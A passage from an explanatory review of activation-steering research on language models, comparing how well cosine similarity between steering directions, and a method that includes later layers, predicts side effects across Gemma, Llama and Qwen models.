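Gong and colleagues take the recurring pairs as evidence of a stable organisation that people find hard to understand. This would explain why the overlaps are not specific to one model's random start. But each autoencoder's 32,768 features form over 500 million possible pairs, so some similar pairs would probably turn up in both models by chance. The pairs that neither judge could connect are the best candidates for accidental overlap, but they aren't proof of it.

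### Related meanings

Cosine predicts side effects much better when the directions represent ordinary contrasts in meaning. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, built 28 such directions, including kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly. For each direction, they subtracted one word's embedding from the other's in ten pairs of antonyms and averaged the results.

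They then shifted the embeddings of 301 words along one direction at a time, by about a third of each embedding's length, and asked Gemma 3 models to rate the words on the other scales. For example, when they moved "winter" towards "beautiful", the model became more likely to say it associated the word more with "kind" than with "cruel".

The average side effect rose in proportion to the cosine in all three sizes of Gemma 3. Many pairs of directions had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, well above the typical cosine of random directions in such large spaces. In the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, the most closely aligned pairs produced average side effects of about 10 percentage points.

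In the 12-billion-parameter model, the cosines between directions correlated at 0.76 with the associations between the same scales in a survey of 1,750 people. Kozlowski and colleagues also tried whitening, a transformation that reduces the overlap between directions by evening out how the embeddings spread. Other researchers had used it to reduce side effects, but here it weakened the match between the models' directions and people's ratings by about 20 per cent. This suggests the overlap contains useful information about meaning, which a model might lose if developers forced all the directions to be at right angles.

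Kozlowski and Boutyline extended the test to the middle layers of Llama and Qwen models in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*. They steered only at the positions of the word being rated, such as "piano", so steering could affect the model's answer only by first changing how the model represented that word. The side effects still followed the cosine similarity between the directions.

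The side effects of steering were much weaker in the 70-billion-parameter Llama than in the 3-billion-parameter version, but the intended effects were also about ten times weaker. The researchers therefore think the side effects shrank mainly because the larger model is harder to steer, rather than because its features are further apart.

The design of both experiments favours cosine as a predictor. The researchers derived the directions from pairs of opposite words and had the models answer by choosing between the same kinds of words, so what they steered was very close to what they measured. They also averaged the effects over hundreds of words, which hides individual words that depart from the pattern.

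### Whole behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tested whether cosine similarity also predicts side effects for broader behaviours, such as thoroughness, empathy or refusing harmful requests. They listed 67 behaviours and built a direction for each by contrasting prompts that called for the behaviour with prompts that discouraged it. In each of Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, 47 to 52 of these directions reliably changed the intended behaviour.

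The researchers steered each model at five strengths on 96 prompts, which included coding problems, angry complaints and borderline harmful requests. This produced about 128,000 answers per model. Another language model then scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

Between 33 and 50 per cent of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, typically a change of 0.20 to 0.25 points. In a small control experiment, random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering it towards detecting harmful intent affected only nine.

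These numbers depend on a language model's scores. A second language model mostly agreed with them, but one of the researchers rated 15 behaviours without seeing the scores and reached the planned level of agreement on only four.

A single contrast between elaborate and brief answers accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation in the side effects. A push that made a model explain more usually also made it give more examples and take more initiative. Answer length alone explained at most 19 per cent of the variation, so the judge's scores did not simply reflect length. About half of the significant side effects remained largely unchanged when the researchers removed the contrast between elaborate and brief answers.

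The cosine between two directions predicted side effects poorly. Ong and colleagues left out one behaviour at a time, fitted a line relating cosine to side effects among the others, and used the line to predict the side effects of the omitted behaviour. Cosine explained 19 per cent of the variation in Qwen2.5-7B, 6 per cent in Gemma-3-4B and 1 per cent in Gemma-3-12B. The best adjusted version in each model explained 19 to 23 per cent, but the best adjustment differed between models, so a developer would have to measure the side effects before knowing which one to use.

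Some developers check whether a new steering direction overlaps with the one for refusing requests. Ong and colleagues found that this overlap did not predict the effect on refusals, so a low cosine similarity between the two directions does not guarantee that steering is safe.

### Effects that run one way

Cosine remains symmetric under any adjustment of this kind, but steering towards A can affect B differently from how steering towards B affects A. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26 per cent had effects of opposite sign, so any symmetric measure must get at least one sign wrong for each of these pairs. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Perhaps thorough answers include more caveats, while a model that stresses its uncertainty says less,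 although Ong and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The two arrows from the graph paper, A at (1, 0) and B at (0.8, 0.6), show how this can happen. Suppose the later layers turn every state (x, y) into (x − 2y, 2y), and the model then reads each feature by taking the dot product of the new state with that feature's original arrow.

- A push along A leaves the later layers as (1, 0), which raises A by 1 and B by 0.8.
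- A push along B leaves them as (−0.4, 1.2), which raises B by 0.4 but lowers A by 0.4.

Each push strengthens its intended feature, but the two pushes' effects on each other's features have opposite signs. The original cosine can't capture this because it leaves out what the later layers do.

Ong and colleagues therefore predicted side effects with a formula that includes the later layers:

predicted effect of A on B = (Wv_A) · r_B

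Here v_A is the steering direction for A. The table W estimates how a change in the steered layer will appear four or five layers later, and r_B is a direction that predicts the judge's score for B from the model's state at that later layer. The researchers estimated W and r_B from at most about 2,000 ordinary answers per model, without any steering. Swapping A and B replaces v_A with v_B and r_B with r_A, so the predicted effect of steering A on B can differ from that of steering B on A.

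The next table shows how well different methods ranked the side effects of a behaviour the researchers had left out. The figures are rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect ranking, and cover only behaviours the researchers could read reliably from the models' states.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Cosine after whitening | 0.244 | 0.274 | 0.248 |
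| Separate readout, no later layers | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
| Separate readout and later layers | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |

Including the later layers helped in all three models, but the predictions were still far from perfect. Errors in measuring the side effects would limit even an ideal method to between 0.83 and 0.91. Most of the remaining error seemed to come from the readouts, because replacing W's estimates with the actual changes after steering improved the ranking little or not at all in two of the models.

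The full method's advantage over plain cosine is less certain for predicting whether a behaviour will increase or decrease. It got 68 to 78 per cent of the signs right among the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, compared with 66 to 75 per cent for plain cosine. In a comparison on matching pairs, the difference could have been due to chance.

Some behaviours change easily whatever the researchers steer. This sensitivity predicted the size of a side effect better than either method did, and alone explained 34 to 49 per cent of the variation in size. A measure of the closeness between two directions does not account for this sensitivity.

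### Mixed directions

A side effect can also occur when two features don't overlap, if the steering direction mixes them. Suppose features A and C are at right angles, but the examples used to find A also tend to contain C. The estimated direction might then point halfway between them, and steering along it would raise both equally. The cause would be the choice of examples rather than the way the model stores A and C.

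Hiramatsu and colleagues found such a mixture in the "unsafe" direction they got by subtracting a model's states for safe answers from its states for unsafe ones. They used a small sparse autoencoder to split this direction into parts, some of which concerned rejecting requests. Removing those parts changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. Directions for broad behaviours such as thoroughness are probably especially prone to this mixing, because texts that show them differ from other texts in many ways.

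More precise directions might therefore reduce side effects, but making them perpendicular to each other isn't enough. Ong and colleagues cite an experiment on personality traits in which behaviours still interfered after researchers did this.

### Ratings, words and behaviours

These results conflict less than they seem, because the researchers measured different things. Kozlowski and colleagues changed one word's meaning and asked the model to choose between two other words. The model had little opportunity to turn that change into something else, and cosine similarity predicted the average result well. Gong and colleagues also measured a single next word, but for features with little in common, and found a similar trend with small effects. Ong and colleagues steered whole answers, in which every word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. Steering towards thoroughness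 can change the plan of an answer, which can then affect many other behaviours.

Some of the scores are also stricter than others. Explaining 19 per cent of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44, which would look like a clear trend on a graph but leave most individual side effects unexplained.

The evidence that closeness predicts side effects is strongest for features with related meanings, which people associate in similar ways. For seemingly unrelated features, the evidence comes mainly from two very small models, and results in larger models were only modestly above those for random words. Stray connections such as interference weights might contribute to these effects, but none of these experiments isolated their role.

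Steering results also don't carry over directly to training. The opposite effects that Ong and colleagues found can't occur in a single small step of gradient descent, because the dot product of two gradients is symmetric, but they might develop over many steps.
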